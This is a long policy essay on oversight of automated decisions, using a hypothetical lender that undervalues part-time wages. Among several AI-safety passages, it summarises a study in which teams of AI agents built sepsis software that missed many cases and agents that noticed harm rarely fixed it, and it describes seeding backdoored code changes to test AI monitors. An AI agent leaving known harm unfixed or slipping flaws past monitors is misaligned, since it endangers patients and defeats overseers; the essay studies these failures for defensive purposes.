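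The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than any of these schemes because it gives researchers a legal claim to data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets the applicants. The platform can ask for changes to a data request on grounds of security or trade secrets, but it cannot choose the researchers. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a related rule covers.

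This addresses favouritism well, but its scope is narrow. The research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination and harm to elections. The Act also gives researchers access to records, but no right to run altered cases through the system. It does not cover lenders, and a debt-advice charity would probably need an academic partner to qualify.

### How many cases it takes to prove a difference

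Access rules also determine what a tester can prove. Suppose the charity suspects that the lender's software wrongly refuses 5 per cent of creditworthy men and 10 per cent of creditworthy women. It needs enough cases to tell a real gap from luck. By convention, a test should report a gap that doesn't exist no more than 5 per cent of the time (the significance level) and detect one that does exist 80 per cent of the time (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

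(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the gap the charity wants to detect. Because the formula squares the gap, small differences take many cases to detect. Comparing 5 per cent with 7.5 per cent would take about 1,470 cases in each group.

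If the lender allowed only 100 cases per group, the charity would have about a 27 per cent chance of detecting the original gap. Otherwise, the lender could truthfully announce that independent testers had found no significant difference, even though its software wrongly refused women twice as often as men. A company that suspends a researcher after 200 queries can get the same result unintentionally. The cap of 50 queries that Stewart proposes for an individual's own case would be too low for this test.

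Testers who can alter the inputs may need fewer runs. Suppose changing the recorded sex from male to female turns an approval into a refusal for 5 per cent of applicants and never does the reverse. About 160 pairs of otherwise identical applications would then be enough to detect this, and the testers would not need to know who would have repaid. But swapping the recorded sex would miss the part-time wages fault, which hurts more women because more women work part-time. Testers can find that fault only by comparing real applicants or by testing the effect of part-time work.

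An agreement to test a lender's software should state how many cases testers can run, whether they may alter the cases, and whether they will get the real outcomes for past borrowers. The lender should also keep the same version of the software available until the tests end. Otherwise early and late results may describe different systems.

### Protect staff who find faults

Employees usually have the access that outsiders lack, but they can lose their jobs for using it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company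 said her dismissal was unconnected to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so it matters a great deal which side has the burden of proof.

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it provides neither compensatory nor punitive damages. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own work may not qualify.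 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

The law's internal procedure is better than its eligibility rules. Employers must let covered staff report anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Any organisation could copy this procedure and open it to all its staff. The quarterly summaries would also give a minority-elected director information that the chief executive might leave out.

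SB 53 would not protect the lender's analyst, because her employer trains no advanced model and its software does not cause deaths. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. She is probably protected if ignoring part-time wages amounts to illegal discrimination, but may not be if it is only a bad mistake.

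The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if their employer has not broken a law. In June 2026, two senators proposed a version that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far but find three significant gaps in it. In mid-October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass the bill. It might not help the analyst, because an unfair refusal is hard to describe as a danger to public safety.

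New York has some of the broadest state protections for whistleblowers. In September 2026, its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. If someone suffers harm after making a report, the employer has to show that it had another reason for its action. But a report must concern a breach of the law, and the AI Act's main rules for credit scoring do not start until December 2027. Before then, an analyst at a European lender would do better to report a breach of data-protection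 law, which the directive also covers.

### Channels for professional disagreement

Whistleblower laws punish retaliation but don't require anyone to consider whether the employee was right. Many faults are matters of judgment rather than misconduct, and some public bodies have a separate channel for raising them.

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to endorse it and put her reasons on file. If she disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted, she can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel of colleagues who played no part in the decision examines her opinion, and one member is chosen from names she has suggested. A senior manager decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal.

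In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed they could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014. He got a reasoned answer from people who understood the subject, although the agency was still judging its own decision. In 2016, seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical weakness at almost every American reactor used a different procedure, one open to the public, to petition their own agency as private citizens.

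The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, and diplomats who use it are entitled to a reply from the department's policy planners. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a message opposing a ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. Neither message persuaded the administration to reverse its policy. These cases show that a right to a reply lets dissenters raise objections but doesn't give them the power to change a decision. Because both cases are famous, and a dissent that quietly succeeded would attract less attention, they don't show how often such channels work.

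The NRC's panel is the part most worth copying. If the lender's analyst and her manager disagree about part-time wages, three people from outside the credit department, one of them chosen by the analyst, could rerun the cases. To make the panel an effective check, the lender would have to let it suspend the disputed rule, at least until the board had considered it.

### Bad faith, security and cost

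Companies object that criminals will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how people behaved, not what they called themselves, so anyone who caused harm or broke the rules would remain liable. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to cut someone off while the suspicious activity is still going on. Where a test could reveal something very dangerous, such as help with making a weapon, vetting testers in advance seems justified. A lender can more simply give testers a separate copy of its system and invented applicants.

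Publishing a flaw before the company has repaired it can also help attackers. The usual 90 days of confidentiality reduces this risk. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target, and the FLARE-AI form reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally.

But that custom comes from computer security and is a poor fit for unfair decisions. Knowing that the lender ignores part-time wages doesn't help anyone attack it, but it does let refused applicants appeal. The fault causes 800 wrong refusals a year, so 90 days of silence would allow almost 200 more. A lender that wants time to fix a fault should first stop the affected refusals. Unless it does, the tester should be free to publish at once.

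The cost of testing is mostly people's time. A computer can score 860 applications in moments, but if it takes 15 minutes to check whether each decision was right, the study needs 215 hours. Outside testers can do much of that work. Reading their reports also costs money, particularly now that AI can write convincing reports of faults that don't exist. The lender could ask for an example it can rerun, and have software try it before staff read the report. Small lenders could share the expense by having their supplier maintain one test copy for all its customers, as long as the supplier also tested each lender's own settings.

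### A duty to respond

Even a sound finding may go unread. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the safety incidents that AI developers report, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. Employers must give staff monthly updates on their reports, which is better, but an employer could spend a year replying only that it is still investigating. A duty to respond therefore needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

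The lender could commit to acknowledging each report within a week and, within 30 days, either confirming the fault or publishing its reasons for rejecting the report. If it confirmed the fault, it would stop refusing people on that basis, repair the software and rerun past refusals. If it missed the deadline, staff would have to review every refusal that the alleged fault could have affected, until the lender answered. The lender would find it hard to ignore a report because these reviews would be more of a burden than replying.

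This would give testers some power over the lender's business, and a false report could be expensive, so the rule should apply only to reports with an example that the lender can reproduce. An independent reviewer should be able to lift the measure within days. If the lender rejects a report, the tester needs to be able to take it to someone else, such as a regulator or an ombudsman with the power to rerun the tests.

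Whoever reported the fault should also be able to test the repair. A lender might fix how its software reads part-time wages from payslips but overlook applicants who prove their income with bank statements. The charity that reported the fault would probably notice, because those applicants would still be asking it for help.

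## Keep minority views visible when AI joins or summarises a discussion

Before the lender's analyst files any report, she will probably raise the problem of part-time wages in a meeting. Suppose she sits on a credit committee with three managers who set her bonus and want to keep the rule. An AI assistant drafts the committee's papers and writes up its discussions. Her objection can go unrecorded because she decides not to voice it or because the assistant leaves it out of the write-up.

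### Why people keep quiet

People often agree with a majority in public while still disagreeing in private, which psychologists call compliance. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people comply to avoid punishment or win rewards, and that the pressure to comply grows as the majority increases to about three people, then levels off. The analyst faces three managers, who may take her silence for agreement.

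A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever he believes. In a 2001 study, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that an appointed critic did less to stimulate good solutions than a sincere dissenter. A group can discount a critic who is only playing a part, and the critic can't raise objections that nobody has told him about. He may also become unpopular with powerful colleagues. An AI has no career to protect, so Lee and colleagues tested whether it could play devil's advocate instead.

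### An AI that argues against the majority

The 96 Korean participants worked in 24 groups, each with three seniors and one junior. Roles were assigned at random. Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a risky one. The seniors could award a bonus, so the junior believed her pay depended on them.

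Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, half the groups had an AI that posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. The other half had the same AI with a relay, through which the junior could send it private messages that it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors knew they were reading an AI's messages, but not that some came from the junior. Mixing the junior's messages with the AI's own counterarguments was meant to hide that anyone in the group disagreed. In *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues had described an earlier version of the relay, which they expected to make people feel safer.

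It had the opposite effect. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, and the amount they typed.

| Juniors' results | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

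Counterarguments alone made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, and hardly changed how safe they felt. The relay made all three ratings worse than they were with no AI. Juniors typed more with the relay, but the increase was not statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons. They also sent about as many messages as before, so there is little evidence that the relay brought more dissent into the discussion.

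Interviews suggest why the relay failed. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The junior had to watch her seniors ignore her own argument, and she couldn't claim it without losing her anonymity. She also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and all of them were playing a role. An employee who could lose her job for disagreeing might value the disguise more. But seniors in a real company would soon find out about the relay, and if the discussion included only one junior, they could guess whose opinions it was posting.

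Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. The counterarguments seem to have made juniors happier with a process they still usually lost, and a company could mistake that for an effective check. (Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have changed their minds.)

Lee and colleagues suggest making the group respond to the AI before the discussion closes. Just before the vote, the lender's AI could post a question about which applicants the rule would wrongly refuse, and each manager would have to type a short reply. This takes a few minutes and gives the analyst a chance to speak in her own name.

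### What summaries leave out

Suppose she does speak, and an AI summary of the meeting goes to the directors, who depend on management for most of what they know. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* measured how well summaries by 18 language models covered each opinion in a large set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage scores for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them were up to 0.08 lower than for everyone else on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. For randomly drawn groups, the gap was close to zero.

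The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions, which scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. The two sets overlapped by less than 10 per cent. People who saw themselves as a minority were often unsure, while the unusual opinions included the idea that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Neither set consists mainly of opposition to what the majority wants, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens to dissent. The scores also came from a model whose ratings matched people's only moderately well. An average gap of 0.08 might mean that every minority opinion fares slightly worse or that a few disappear, which would be much more serious for the people who held them.

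Models also change the kind of argument people make. *DOCKET* (2026) compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments written by people. Claims about procedure made up 60 per cent of the models' claims but 16 per cent of people's. Claims from experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8 per cent. A part-time worker who asks a chatbot to write to the lender may send a complaint about its consultation procedure that doesn't mention she has repaid every loan.

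In the real comments, companies wrote mainly about cost, unions about safety and law firms about legal authority. No group raised every concern, so an organisation needs to hear from all of them. Asking a model to imagine their views won't give the same result. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which explores using AI characters to raise missing perspectives, cites evidence that models portray minority views less accurately and may caricature them. Such a character could remind the lender's committee that it has forgotten part-time workers, but the committee would still need to ask some of those workers for their views.

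### How British departments sort consultation responses

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes from all the responses to a question. Officials edit the list, and the tool then assigns each response to one or more themes. Officials can see how common each theme is and open the original responses. Horton (2025), in *Government-Built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that Consult grouped thousands of the more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours.

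Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the Consult tool on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. The 125 people who checked its work left its themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, whereas two checkers agreed exactly on 65 per cent. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, the tool scored 0.816 against a checker, and two checkers scored 0.710 against each other. The evaluation concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process. But the checkers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, so approving it without thinking counted as agreement, and half the checks took 19 seconds or less.

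The evaluation also reveals little about minority views. It tested whether the tool's errors changed the ranking of themes, but left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. If 50,000 people answered a question, almost 2,500 of them could share an objection that this test ignored. The checkers found that about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in the main test (4.5 per cent) made a substantive point that was not on the list of themes. Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the list missed no common theme. It is also a good reason to read those 3,200 responses, which would take about 53 hours at a minute each.

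The Department for Transport's consultation analysis tool searches separately for rare but important points, called "golden insights". The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports two tests. In the first, people listed the main themes without seeing the tool's list, and the tool found 75 per cent of them. In the second, officials amended the tool's list, and the tool had found 90 per cent of the themes on the final version. The tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's list first may explain only part of the difference. The department tested the rare points only by the second method, which favours the tool. Officials can also drop themes and rare points they consider irrelevant, so they could remove an objection to their own policy after the tool had found it.

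People who analyse responses by hand miss rare views too. The department's guidance recommends drawing up themes from 100 to 200 responses. If 50 people out of 10,000 raise an objection, a random sample of 150 responses has a 47 per cent chance of missing it. Software that reads every response should do better, and departments should use it to look for rare objections as well as to count common ones. They should then publish every theme that officials dropped, with the reason.

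The choice of method also affects what a department finds. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. People likely to object should therefore be able to comment on the method before anyone sees the results.

### A machine that looks for common ground

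In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published a study of a system that writes a statement for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) gives the number of participants as 5,734 UK residents. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

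1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, for example on lowering the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

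*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised after a round of written criticism gave minority opinions more than proportional weight, so such a round can help dissenters.

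Dissenters still do not control the wording, and the system selects statements for their appeal to the group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. In practice, the lender's committee might unanimously endorse a promise to "keep income rules under review", which would completely hide the analyst's objection.

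Much also depends on how the system combines people's preferences. Suppose the four committee members would score one statement 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average and would win a vote by three to one. A rule based only on the lowest score would choose the second. Researchers tried both averaging and a rule that favours the least satisfied members in an earlier system, and Tessler and colleagues note that designers could adjust the method to amplify minorities. But a rule based on how strongly people feel rewards anyone who exaggerates, and whoever runs the system can change the rule without the group noticing.

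*Habermolt* (2026) gives participants AI representatives to reduce the reading, writing and returning they still have to do as a discussion develops. It also describes an older system, Pol.is, which asks people to vote on one another's statements and then maps where they disagree. Such a map is more useful to dissenters than a consensus statement because it shows decision-makers how much opposition there is. A committee could still use the Habermas Machine to look for a compromise, as long as it didn't treat the result as a record of what everyone thought.

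### When nobody in a team of AI agents objects

Sometimes the discussion is among AI agents. At the lender, one agent might read payslips, a second score applicants and a third write the refusal letters. Each could follow its instructions while the process as a whole counted part-time wages as zero.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had teams of nine agents build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed case would be fatal, but treatment was expensive, and no software could meet the targets for both safety and cost. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote code, all using the same Claude model. With three of the five models tested, the team's software caught far fewer cases than software built by a single agent, with gaps of 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. With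 the other two models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished software less often, and agents that noticed harm were less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

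The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. A safety lead without the specification helped less consistently. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. The study tested only five models, all from Anthropic, and used one of them to label the agents' behaviour.

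A safety lead is an appointed critic, like a devil's advocate, but it can change the product. Reviewers could hold up one piece of work, while the lead was responsible for the whole. The lender should likewise have one agent test the complete process on real applications, and name a staff member who receives the results and can stop the system. Part-time workers would still need their own representatives, because the agent would pursue only the safety goals management wrote down.

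### Let dissenters write their own part of the record

The simplest protection against a bad summary is a minority statement that the dissenter writes herself and the organisation attaches unedited. It belongs on the first page, beside the AI's summary, because directors may never open an appendix. A 500-word limit would let a director read it in about two minutes. The chair should be able to remove only material that would be unlawful to circulate, such as a customer's private details, and should mark any removal.

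A department can't attach 50,000 statements. It could let people sign one another's statements, then attach the 20 with the most signatures, which a minister could read in about 40 minutes. Choosing by signatures favours organised campaigns, so a few of the 20 places should go to statements drawn at random from the rest.

Dissenters should also be able to correct the summary. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes and analyses small-group conversations while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its interpretation. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* recommends summaries that readers can trace back to the evidence and that the people represented can contest. In practice, each claim in a summary should link to the comments it is based on, and a committee's minutes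 should not become final until each dissenter has checked the account of her view.

A dissenter who signs her statement can answer questions about it, get credit if she is right, and avoid having seniors give it less weight, as they did with the AI's messages. But signing also exposes her to retaliation. Anonymity protects her only if many people could have written the statement, which is plausible in a public consultation but not on a committee of four. The analyst might do better to ask a minority-elected director or an ombudsman to confirm that she knows the subject and then present her statement under his own name. She should make the choice, because only she knows what she risks.

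She may want an AI to help her find documents and test her argument. The committee's assistant is a poor choice because the chair gives it its instructions and management may be able to read her drafts. Using an outside assistant could leak customers' data. The lender could offer several approved assistants with workspaces that managers cannot open. Given the results in *DOCKET*, a good assistant would first ask what she had seen, then leave those facts in her own words.

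An attached statement only gives dissenters a voice unless somebody has to respond to it. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to answer significant comments on proposed rules, and courts can block a rule if an agency doesn't. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered one objection. Britain may be moving in the other direction. Consultation Guru's *Do we REALLY want a ‘Minister for Not Listening’?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 letter in which the Chancellor, the finance minister, proposes to repeal statutory requirements to consult unless there is a case for keeping them.

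The lender can create its own duty to answer the minority statement. Before the committee's decision takes effect, a named manager would have to accept or reject each of the statement's factual claims and give evidence for any rejection. Naming one manager prevents the three from leaving the task to each other. The analyst could take a claim to an independent panel that could suspend the rule if the manager doesn't answer or she thinks his evidence is wrong.

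People could use this duty to obstruct decisions, so it should cover only claims that would change the decision if true. AI can also reduce the work by grouping identical comments, so that 5,000 copies of one email need only one reply. AI should not write the replies unaided, because a dissenter's assistant and a manager's assistant could then exchange several pages without the manager checking how the software treats a part-time worker's payslip.

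## Test whether the checks work

The lender could adopt every check described so far and still correct almost no wrong refusals if appeals go to an inbox that nobody opens. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways to find out whether human oversight works. A checklist covers whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and testers measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and override them correctly. Empirical tests cost more because they need people who know how to run such studies, but a lender with an unread inbox could pass the checklist.

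Testing also has to continue after launch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before launch cannot cover everything a flexible AI agent might do, and that reviewing its outputs does not reliably catch the errors those tests miss.

### Follow one objection from notice to remedy

Before launch, a tester should play a part-time worker whom the software wrongly refuses. She should be new to the lender's procedures, and the staff who handle her objection should not know which case is hers. She records the date of each step, and her notes might look like this:

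| Step | Day | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter arrives | 3 | The right to object is on page four, with a deadline of day 17 |
| She asks for her records | 4 | The lender has no form for this |
| Records arrive | 24 | The deadline has passed |
| She objects | 25 | A clerk accepts the late objection as a favour |
| Reviewer reverses the refusal | 40 | The reviewer finds the missing wages |
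| Lender pays out the loan | 61 | The payments team could not override the software |
| Lender reopens similar refusals | Never | Nobody has this job |

The lender might advertise that its reviewer took 15 days, but the applicant waited 61 days for her loan. A better reviewer would not have helped with the deadline or the similar refusals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes timing the oversight of AI agents in separate stages, from an agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a repair.

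Several testers should try each route, including by telephone and without fluent English, because a single tester may get through by luck. When auditors for New York State's comptroller called New York City's 311 hotline with questions about hiring software, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A tester who called only once would have had a one-in-four chance of getting through and concluding that the hotline worked.

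The organisation should also set a pass mark before it sees the results. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI scribes, which write medical notes from recorded consultations. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 approved suppliers made errors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine invented information. The test was reasonable and had the right medical evaluators, but accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of the total score, against 30 per cent for having a presence in Ontario. A supplier could score zero for accuracy and still win approval, so the evaluators' findings could hardly affect the outcome. Suppliers also produced the notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted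 the best result.

### Place known errors among the real cases

Once the system is running, the lender can plant cases that contain a known error and see whether anyone catches it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes the same method for AI companies, using flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. The test measures the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

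Suppose the lender claims that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong refusals. An outside tester mixes 50 invented wrong refusals into the appeals, and the reviewers reverse 30 of them, or 60 per cent. Another 50 cases might have given a slightly different result, so the tester should report a range. For a share p of n cases, a standard choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

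For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the formula gives (0.638 ± 0.141) ÷ 1.077, or about 46 to 72 per cent. The lender's claim of 80 per cent is above that range, so it fails.

| Wrong refusals caught | Share | 95 per cent interval | The claim of 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% | Survives because the test is so small |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46–72% | Fails |
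| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% | Survives, but the true rate could be well below 80 |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81–97% | The evidence supports it |

Reviewers who reversed every refusal would catch all 50 errors, so the tester should add 50 sound refusals. If the reviewers reversed 30 of the wrong refusals and 28 of the sound ones, they would be doing little better than guessing. The errors should also vary, because reviewers who catch every error of one kind and none of another need different help from reviewers who catch half of each. For example, some files might list a debt that the applicant has repaid, and others might come with an AI summary that omits her best evidence.

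Seeded cases can also test whether extra reviewers help. In New South Wales, at least three people look at every camera-detected seatbelt offence before the state issues a fine, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. If each reviewer independently caught 60 per cent of errors, together they would miss about 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But three people who see the same cropped image may make the same mistake, and each may rely on the others to look carefully. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers to ask about their compliance with the EU's AI Act, including whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer should also ask how many errors the second person catches.

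Seeded appeals can't show how many wrongly refused people never object. The lender, like the health insurers, therefore also needs to check a random sample of unappealed refusals. Suppose there are 9,500 such refusals in a year, and 40 of a sample of 200 are wrong. That suggests about 1,900 wrong refusals, with a range of roughly 1,400 to 2,500. If appeals corrected 60 refusals that year, the correction rate was between 2 and 4 per cent.

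### What New York City's audit law produced

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City that use certain hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, of which 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city.

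The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law because managers give some other factor as much weight as the score. A missing report might also mean that the employer uses no such tool or has hidden the report on its website. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rule, which the study calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other sectors may differ.

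The published audits compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. American practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Posting a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and an employer that posts nothing can say its tool is out of scope. A rule that relies on publication therefore needs someone other than the employer to decide who must publish.

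Enforcement was no stronger. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. The misrouted calls may be one reason. DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

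The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and will probably enforce the city's rules more aggressively. Repeating the test calls would be a cheap way to see whether job applicants have benefited.

### Duties that other public bodies have not carried out

The city's own use of AI has similar gaps. It still has no complete list of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would handle complaints, was due by June 2026. By August the budget included six posts for it, but the city had announced nothing further about its work.

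Agencies have not always published the AI inventories the law requires. The US Small Business Administration published none of those it owed for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It published its first in March 2026. A published inventory can also lawfully omit many uses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, but 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research, so the public list would have shown fewer than half. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

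IDM reports that all ten agencies state auditors examined in New South Wales keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that a state review found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. These findings don't prove that the agencies' systems make bad decisions. An auditor who asks only whether an agency has a register will miss most of these problems, so she should pick a few systems she knows are in use and check whether the register contains them.

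### Measures to publish, and how each can mislead

An organisation should publish several measures, because each is easy to misread or to improve without helping anyone.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of affected people notified | The lender may count letters whose recipients never find the right to object on page four | Share of a sample who can say how to object |
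| Share who object | A low rate may reflect ignorance of the right, fear or satisfaction | Reasons that a sample of non-objectors give |
| Reversal rate | A high rate may reflect good reviewers, poor first decisions or missing paperwork | Results from seeded cases, both wrong and sound |
| Correction rate | The organisation can raise it by failing to recognise its own errors | Who judged the sample, its size and the interval |
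| Time to remedy | The clock may stop at the ruling, and an average can hide the longest waits | The median, the slowest tenth and all cases still open |
| Changes made to the system | Ten trivial changes look better than one important repair | Number of past decisions that each change corrected |
| Retaliation complaints | Zero may mean that staff are too frightened to complain | An anonymous survey, and objectors' pay and posts a year later |

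The low objection rate is the easiest of these to mistake for good news. Suppose 2 per cent of refused applicants object, and a survey finds that only 10 per cent knew they could. If everyone who objected came from that 10 per cent, one in five of those who knew they could object did so. If the lender moved the notice from page four to the first page and the rate rose to 8 per cent, its check would have improved, although a newspaper might report that complaints had quadrupled. Managers whose bonus depends on a low rate would have good reason not to move the notice.

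The lender should also make results available by group where the group is large enough, since a good average can hide that part-time workers rarely object. For small groups, the lender could give the figures to an ombudsman in confidence, because publishing them might identify people.

### Signs of a captured check

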